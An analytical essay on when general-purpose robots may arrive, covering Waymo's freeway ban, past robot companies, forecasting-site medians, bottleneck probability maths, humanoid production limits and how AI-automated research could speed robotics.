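| November 11 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

The company then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state but has continued rides on city streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably deal with roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has not set a date for a decision. Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

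Roadworks are not especially rare, but layouts that confuse a self-driving car may be. McLaughlin (2026), in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones*, quotes a federal report that gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition of cones would not fix the second problem. Engineers have to balance avoiding construction zones against avoiding other hazards, and a change that helps in one situation can cause trouble in another.

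The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 5. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a site that confuses one of them is likely to confuse others, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well notice it. A fleet of identical household robots could have the same problem if, for example, a manufacturer changed the design of a popular detergent bottle.

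Even so, by Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, or about 3 instead of 58.

An independent study by IIHS also found a large benefit, though over fewer miles. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, based on a small sample. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. However, Waymo calculated its human crash rates from surface streets, so its figures provide little evidence about whether its cars are safer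 than human drivers on freeways.

A taxi service can work around a missing ability by taking slower routes. Waymo was therefore able to stop using freeways and still give half a million rides a week, although trips to airports became less convenient. A household robot that couldn't be trusted near a hot stove could still be useful for laundry, but it couldn't cook.

### Robots that found a market and stayed narrow

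iRobot, a company that Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models crossed a room almost at random. That was good enough, because a patch of floor that the robot missed one day would probably get cleaned the next. Later models mapped the home. Brooks says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, which is far more experience of real households than any humanoid company has.

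After more than 20 years, these robots still mainly clean floors. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a small arm that can pick up light objects such as socks, but this is a minor extension of the job. iRobot's success didn't fund a general-purpose robot either. Cheaper competitors took much of its market, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

This is evidence against the idea that a large market for one household job naturally leads to others. A robot vacuum collects maps and learns where it gets stuck, but it learns almost nothing about lifting a cup. The evidence is weaker against companies whose robots already have arms and learn from their work, because most Roombas followed methods that engineers had written and so had no data flywheel of the kind Levine describes.

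Brooks thinks that even moving around a home remains difficult for robots. In summer 2026 he wrote that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He dismissed the "homes" in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear paths. Soon afterwards, Figure ran its trials in 30 rented homes, which partly addresses his objection, but those homes were also fairly tidy.

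Starship Technologies, which two of Skype's founders started in 2014, found a market for small six-wheeled robots that carry food and groceries along pavements. It began regular commercial deliveries in 2018 and expanded to university campuses the next year. By October 2025 its roughly 2,700 robots had made about 9 million deliveries. Waymo now gives that many rides in about four months.

Starship's robots avoid most of the physical work of delivery, such as climbing steps, opening doors and putting bags down gently. Brooks points out that food delivery robots generally need at least three people for each order: one to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator who can take over. He thinks nobody has plausibly demonstrated a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house.

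The robots probably spread slowly for economic and legal reasons as well. Each delivery brings in little money, so a new area needs many orders within a short distance. It also needs suitable pavements and permission to use them. In 2017, San Francisco limited pavement robots to a handful. Better manipulation would not have removed these obstacles, and sales forecasts have to allow for them even when a robot works.

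### General-purpose efforts that closed

Brooks also founded Rethink Robotics, which tried to make factory robots much easier to set up. In 2012 it launched Baxter, a two-armed robot that cost about $22,000. A worker could teach it a job by moving its arms. Springs in its joints made it safer to stand beside but less precise. Universities liked Baxter, but too few factories bought it or its more precise one-armed successor, Sawyer.

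Rethink closed in October 2018. Its chief executive, Scott Eckert, said that sales had been disappointing and that the company had run short of cash after a planned sale of the company fell through. By then the Danish company Universal Robots had sold about 25,000 simpler arms. Rethink was right that setting up a robot cost too much, but it had removed only part of that cost. A factory still had to fit the right gripper and arrange the parts neatly for the robot, and easy teaching helped little if the arm was then too inaccurate to put a part into a hole.

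Alphabet's Everyday Robots was closer to the giant-leap strategy. From 2016 its team built one-armed robots on wheels that were meant to learn many everyday jobs. More than 100 of them wiped cafeteria tables and sorted rubbish in Google's offices. Alphabet closed the project as a separate business in early 2023. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who led it, later wrote that the company had cited overall costs. In his view, robots that can live among people need many years of patient investment.

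The project failed as a business but helped to produce today's robot foundation models. Google researchers, including Hausman, had used 13 of its robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. They used this data to train RT-1, one of the first large models to control a robot across hundreds of tasks. Hausman then left to help start Physical Intelligence.

Rethink had customers but did not earn enough from them. Everyday Robots had a rich parent company, Alphabet, but no product that could cover its costs. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which was carrying passengers in two cities by 2023. A company that puts general ability first therefore needs patient investors and signs of progress they can recognise. Paid work on narrow tasks can provide both money and evidence of progress, even if the data it produces is of limited use.

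### How well the driving analogy fits

Roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, whom Understanding AI quotes, wrote recently that in learned manipulation, "it feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars." If learned manipulation in 2026 is where self-driving was in 2015 and progresses at the same pace, household robots will start working unsupervised in one small area in about 2031 and reach Waymo's present scale in about 2037. These dates depend on the analogy, and large differences between the two technologies could make them too early or too late.

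Several differences between cars and robots make robots harder to develop. People buy cars to drive themselves, so Tesla could sell millions before its software worked well. Its customers also supplied the right kind of data for free, because their steering provided examples of competent driving. A household robot is of little use unless it works autonomously or a paid operator controls it remotely. The nearest equivalent to Tesla's driving data is Figure's recordings of people doing housework, but these contain no robot commands.

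Driving is also one task. Its outputs are mostly steering and speed, the main aim is to avoid touching anything, and roads have standard signs, markings and rules. A household robot has to touch things all day, in kitchens that every family arranges differently. Waymo can map a street once and use the map for thousands of passengers, but a map of someone's cupboards helps only that household and goes out of date when items are moved.

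According to IIHS, no car can yet drive without human input in all conditions. If driving alone is still not fully automated after 17 years, automating most physical jobs could take much longer.

On the other hand, other robots can be useful while being much less reliable than a self-driving car. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, which is more than 13,000 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. A self-driving car has to do better than that. Dyna's napkin robot failed about once every five hours and was still good enough for a business to use. Levine argues that many household mistakes are easy to correct. A wheeled robot that can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait for help, whereas a car that stops may block an ambulance. But some robots, such as one that lifts an elderly person out of bed,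 may need to be as reliable as a self-driving car.

Today's robot companies also start with much better software than Google's self-driving team had in 2009, when no neural network could sensibly describe an unfamiliar scene. They can begin with models that recognise almost any household object and can roughly describe how people use it. This should save them several of the years that Google's team spent on perception.

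Better AI models probably won't spare robot developers the rare situations that remain late in development. Waymo's parent company makes Gemini, one of the best general AI models, yet Waymo's cars still drove into marked roadworks in November 2026. Waymo may not run such a large model in every car, since a car has to react in a fraction of a second. A robot folding laundry can take longer to respond, so better models may help it more.

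These differences make the dates from the driving analogy too late for a robot that does a few forgiving jobs in a home, because it needs far less reliability than a self-driving taxi. The dates are too early for a robot that can do most physical work, because it has to handle the rare situations of hundreds of jobs, some of them as unforgiving as driving.

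## Forecasts for general-purpose robots and how bottlenecks change them

Published forecasts for robots that can do most of what people do range from about 2030 to the 2070s. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different things, though some of it reflects real disagreement.

### What individual forecasters expect

In September 2025, Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine said five years was a good median, which means about 2030. He described a robot that could be told once when to have dinner ready and which day to do the laundry, and would then carry on for six months or a year. He thought this would take the right combination of known ideas rather than profoundly new ones, along with a bit of luck. Patel inferred that robots could then do most blue-collar work. Levine declined to say what share of physical labour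 they could do, so his forecast applies only to housekeeping robots.

Levine also hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a useful job for real customers. Weave's laundry robots, which use models from his company, Physical Intelligence, now do this. But this was a much easier prediction, and his company could help make it true.

In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply even if every human died. This is a much harder milestone, since machines would have to mine quartz, make chips, run power plants and repair one another. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

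Cotra's number also covers a route in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and hardly needs humanoids. For robots, she suspects that intelligence is the main bottleneck, while Lee thinks hands, energy use and repair costs are also far from good enough. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a satisfactory prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Both would watch how fast hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he is wrong.

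Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed them every year. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year.

| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Correct, scored early |
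| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and, he hopes, by 2040) | Still open |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | Product dates "in real danger" |

Only fast progress can refute a prediction of this form. If nobody ever builds a robot that helps elderly people out of bed, Brooks will still have been right that it wouldn't happen before 2028. He seems to use "in real danger" to mean that he now expects the home robots after those years, which wouldn't make the predictions false. His record therefore supports his scepticism about early dates but is a poor guide to when robots will arrive.

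In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points would run in a major American city before 2032. Waymo has arguably refuted that prediction. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars don't drive themselves, because remote staff can intervene. That may be a fair reading of what people meant by "driverless" in 2018, but passengers already have most of the service he described.

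Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also tracks a newer prediction that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly before then, so a robot hand could be good enough for most jobs by 2036 without proving him wrong. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, predicted that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, which looks right so far.

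There seems to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 on when robotics experts expect general-purpose robots to arrive. The closest substitutes are forecasting sites, whose users don't need to know much about robots.

### How the date depends on the task

Metaculus is a site that combines its users' predictions. One of its questions is *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer?* The table compares the median answer with the medians for four other tasks.

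| What robots have to do | Median date | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | November 2025 | 219 |
| Build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | June 2026 | 19 |
| Do household work reliably and generally | April 2032 | November 2025 | 53 |
| Build a small house on their own | August 2032 | December 2026 | 16 |
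| Change a nappy reliably and safely | July 2041 | November 2025 | 18 |

On these medians, Metaculus users expect robots to build a house nine years before the public can buy a robot that changes nappies, though few people would call house building the easier job for a human. A nappy-changing robot must avoid hurting the baby, and Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) also requires it to be on sale to the public and to work unassisted. The exact gap is unreliable because so few people answered and the two forecasts were made a year apart.

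The ranges are also wide. Metaculus users gave the household robot a one-in-four chance of arriving by March 2029 and the same chance of arriving after 2037. For the nappy robot, the corresponding dates were 2033 and 2061.

A forecast can depend as much on the question's wording as on the task. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030 stood at 49 percent in December 2025. The Metaculus range at about the same time implies roughly 30 percent. Manifold's question counts a robot developed anywhere in the world, so it could resolve positively even if no family can buy one. Another market, *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*, stood at 40 percent in November 2025. A narrow robot trained only for that task would count.

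A Metaculus question about artificial general intelligence includes a robotics test. According to Longterm Wiki, a robot has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, and a single demonstration is enough. A robot that failed 99 times and succeeded once on camera would pass this test but would be nowhere near passing the nappy question.

Forecasts have moved in different directions. In October 2024, Metaculus users expected the nappy robot in June 2040. Thirteen months later they expected it in July 2041, so it was 15 years and 8 months away both times. The Manifold estimate for household robots fell from 67 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent that December. But Metaculus users have become much more optimistic about a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and learns new tasks from video. In October 2025 they gave it about a 42 percent chance of going on sale before 2030, and by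 July 2026 they gave it 74 percent. Part of this rise may reflect the question's wording, because the site lists uncertainty over the resolution criteria among the factors that raise the probability.

A general-purpose robot only has to do most physical jobs. If all jobs were ranked by when robots will master them, it would arrive around the middle of the ranking, whereas a robot that can do everything would arrive at the end. The nappy date is therefore probably too late, and the computer date is too early because it covers only one task.

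### Four problems with even odds

A bottleneck delays a forecast because a robot that needs several abilities arrives only when the last one does. Suppose a household robot needs fine touch, recovery from mistakes, memory over long tasks and safety near people, and researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving each of these by the end of 2032. If the four are independent, the chance of solving them all is

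0.5^4 = 6 percent.

If either all four problems are solved or none are, the chance of solving all four is 50 percent. For independent problems to have the same joint chance, each needs a probability of 0.5^(1/4), or 84 percent.

This can change a forecast by many years. Suppose that, from the end of 2026, each problem has a constant yearly chance of being solved, and a 50 percent chance of being solved within six years. That cumulative chance takes almost 16 years to reach 84 percent. The median date for the whole robot is the end of 2032 if the problems are all solved together, and late 2042 if they are solved independently. Two forecasters who agree about every sub-problem could therefore differ by ten years about the robot.

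The truth is probably somewhere in between. One way to model this is to assume that robotics is equally likely to be fairly easy or fairly hard, and that this affects all four problems.

| Chance of solving each problem if robotics is easy | Chance if it is hard | Overall chance for each | Chance of solving all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 33% |
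| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, for example, the joint chance is half of 0.8^4 plus half of 0.2^4. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where robotics is easy.

Correlation matters much less when one problem is far behind the others. If three of the problems have chances of 95, 90 and 90 percent and the fourth has 30 percent, the joint chance is 23 percent if they are independent and at most 30 percent if they are not, so a forecaster should spend most of the effort on the fourth problem.

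Whether a partial solution is enough in this calculation depends on the standard that a job requires. Grasping that works well in an orderly warehouse is good enough for some jobs but not for others. The chance that grasping is good enough for a laundromat with remote helpers may already be close to 100 percent, while the chance that it will be good enough for a home with a baby by 2032 could be far lower. So the same research can justify an early forecast for narrow robots and a late one for general-purpose robots.

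### Are the problems likely to fall together?

The main evidence for a strong correlation is that one pretrained model improves many handling skills at once. A better model or a larger collection of human recordings would probably help robots fold, tidy and recover from mistakes. Planning may improve along with AI in general. Epoch AI expects ordinary language and vision models to play a growing part in interpreting tasks and tracking progress. It notes that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus robots.

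On the other side, robots have been delivering food for years but can't yet cook it, which rules out all abilities arriving at once. This is weaker evidence against correlation than it seems, because abilities can improve for a common reason and still reach a useful level at different times if some, like walking around a building, start closer to it.

Unexpected progress is more informative about whether two abilities are linked. If robots suddenly get much better at folding laundry, that ability is probably linked to plugging in cables if forecasters have to move up their dates for both, and probably not if they only have to move up the date for laundry.

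Problems with the robot's body are less closely tied to the other bottlenecks. More training data won't stop a hand from wearing out after a month or make a standards committee finish sooner. Suppose touch, recovery and memory are software problems that will be solved together or not at all, while safety near people depends on the robot's legs and is independent of them. If the software problems and the safety problem each have a 50 percent chance of being solved, the chance that both are solved is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent.

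Money creates some link even there. If a robot's software could suddenly do most jobs, investors would pour money into better hands and legs. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely good hands are in a world where the software already works, which is probably more likely than in the world as it is. In symbols, with A to D standing for the four solutions,

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

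This formula is always correct. Multiplying the four separate probabilities is correct only if the problems are independent.

### Workarounds and long lists

Multiplying the probabilities of each ability can make a forecast too pessimistic if a robot doesn't need one of them. Holson's peanut butter and sock challenges, for example, turned out not to need force sensing or many-fingered hands, and a wheeled robot avoids most of the danger of falling. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

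Suppose that each of four independent problems has a 50 percent chance of a solution and, separately, a 50 percent chance of a workaround. Each then has a 75 percent chance of no longer holding the robot back, and the joint chance rises from 6 percent to

0.75^4 = 32 percent.

But a workaround often helps only in some places. A factory, for example, can install bigger knobs more easily than a family can. Workarounds therefore speed up the arrival of useful robots more than that of general-purpose ones.

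The calculation can also make any forecast look very unlikely if someone keeps adding requirements. If each requirement is independent and has a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them is 28 percent for 12 requirements and 4 percent for 30. A critic could split "good hands" into strength, speed, touch, durability and price, multiply five probabilities instead of using one, and get a much lower answer without any new evidence about hands.

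In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks lists 12 things a person must accept to believe the promises of many humanoid companies. The list is a useful check on those companies. He doesn't attach probabilities to the items, and doing so would count some weaknesses twice. Poor balance largely explains both why the robots are unsafe to stand near when they walk and why they can't get up after a fall. Short battery life and the inability to recharge without help are both power problems. Some items also describe robots only as they were at a particular time. Brooks wrote that batteries last minutes rather than hours, whereas McKinsey puts most humanoids at two to four hours.

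*15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) also lists many difficulties. Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, is responding to a widespread belief in San Francisco that humanoids will soon take over physical work. The 15 difficulties are a good reason to expect delays, but they don't imply that 15 separate breakthroughs are needed.

A forecaster can guard against this by removing any requirement that a robot could do most jobs without, and by merging requirements that would probably have the same solution. Few lists are likely to have more than four or five left.

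### From a working robot to millions

After a company builds a general-purpose robot, it still has to make a lot of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly production could grow.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
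| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security.

Denain and Rivière then looked at how production changed when demand suddenly jumped, mostly in wartime. In the table, a growth rate of 2 means output doubled each year.

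| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
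| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took a 1.4- to 2.2-fold acceleration as typical, leaving out the fastest and slowest cases. They then supposed that robots become useful enough to cause this acceleration at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth each year. The acceleration would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, so after three years the world would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

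Limits on factories and parts lower that estimate. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, though an American car factory can be converted in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type each year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so the limit is

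3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Even this assumes that nobody else gets any reducers. By contrast, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think that output could rise 10-fold to 30-fold if demand jumped. Robots with complicated hands would need more reducers. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if many companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

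With all this included, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. These estimates assume that robots become useful enough for demand to jump at the end of 2027. If that happens in 2032 instead, the same build-up would end in about 2035, though it would probably start from a higher level.

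Even making 10 million robots a year would leave most physical work to people. A robot that works 20 hours a day does about as many hours as 3.6 full-time workers, so if each robot were as fast as a person, a year's output would replace at most 36 million of the billions of people who do physical work. The total also depends on how long the robots last, which is why Lee cares so much about repair. Making 10 million a year can sustain a fleet of 30 million if each robot lasts three years, but only 10 million if each lasts one.

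Brooks and Epoch AI's researchers have very different ideas of what counts as fast. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* says that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies need over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. In his January scorecard, he writes that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38 percent a year for eight years, which he calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid production would grow from 16,000 in 2025 to only 80,000 in 2030. Robot production can grow faster than that, since production of four-legged robots has been growing about 130 percent a year. But nobody has yet kept up such growth while making millions of machines as complicated as a humanoid.

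*Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million Optimus robots a year. That is twice the limit that Denain and Rivière calculated from existing supplies of reducers, so Tesla's suppliers would need to expand a great deal. Metaculus users give an 80 percent chance that some company or government will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

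It is less clear whether customers will want so many robots. Palihapitiya also cites research by the AI company Anthropic finding that robots are now cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of American working time. Brooks cites a chief executive who predicted that 10 percent of American households would have humanoids by 2030, or about 13 million robots. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected total sales of about 3.5 million household humanoids worldwide before 2031. The chief executive's forecast would require a very useful robot almost immediately, followed by production near the top of Epoch AI's range.

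### Could AI researchers get there sooner?

General-purpose robots could arrive earlier than all of these forecasts if AI takes over the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

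Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

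The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their dates could easily be wrong by a year or two. For robotics, that would matter less than what happens after such AI arrives, since white-collar work includes almost nothing a robot would do.

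Newman once gave three reasons to expect capable robots within a few years after AI can do most knowledge work. Robot software was already improving quickly, such AI would speed up that improvement, and investors would spend enormous sums once such robots seemed close. But he called this argument "handwaving" in Second Thoughts, and was unsure about progress in hardware.

The argument is fairly strong for software. AI researchers could design better training methods, write simulators, label recordings and diagnose failures. If Cotra is right that intelligence is the main bottleneck, their improvements could make existing robots much more useful within months, because a company can send new software to every compatible machine at once.

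The case for rapid progress from automated research is weaker for anything that needs physical testing. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, argues that a lack of physical resources holds back discoveries more than a lack of researchers does. *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports his estimate that AI companies use their chips for research at about 35 percent of the best possible efficiency. Automated researchers might raise this to 90 percent, but that gain of about 2.6 times can't be repeated. McGrew also points out that even an AI with a perfect design for a factory needs bulldozers to clear the site. He now runs an industrial start-up, so he has an interest in people believing that the physical world is the bottleneck.

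A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a share s of development time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If building, testing and repairing robots takes half of development time, AI that does everything else ten times as fast would make development only 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would double its speed. If this physical work takes a fifth of the time, development would be 3.6 times as fast in the first case and 5 times as fast in the second.

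Suppose that general-purpose robots are ten years of work away at today's pace, that half of this work is physical, and that the tenfold speed-up begins at the end of 2027. The nine years of work remaining by then would take about five years, so the robots would arrive in late 2032 instead of 2036. Companies would then need a few years to make millions of them. This is a big change to the forecast, but robotics would still advance much more slowly than Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to advance.

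AI could also reduce the physical share itself by choosing more informative experiments, catching design faults in simulation or running thousands of robots in parallel. If it halved the physical work in the example, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 3.3 times. Wear would still take months to appear, although engineers can sometimes speed it up by overloading a part. Lee adds that manufacturing relies on unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on such knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error.

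Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar view about the order of events. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of copies of even a perfect humanoid would take years. Robots that build robots would eventually shorten this delay. Denain and Rivière left that effect out and assumed that ordinary people would run the factories, so their estimates may be too low for a world with superhuman AI. But the effect can't be large until many capable robots exist.

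Automated research would therefore probably overtake the commercial path in software first. After one demonstration, a new general model might fold towels better than the system of a company that had spent years collecting towel-folding data. The company's robots, suppliers, repair records and customers would be harder to replace, because superhuman AI would need machines to control and places to test them. Fast AI progress would reduce the value of narrow training data, but it could increase the value of working robots in the field for at least the first few years.
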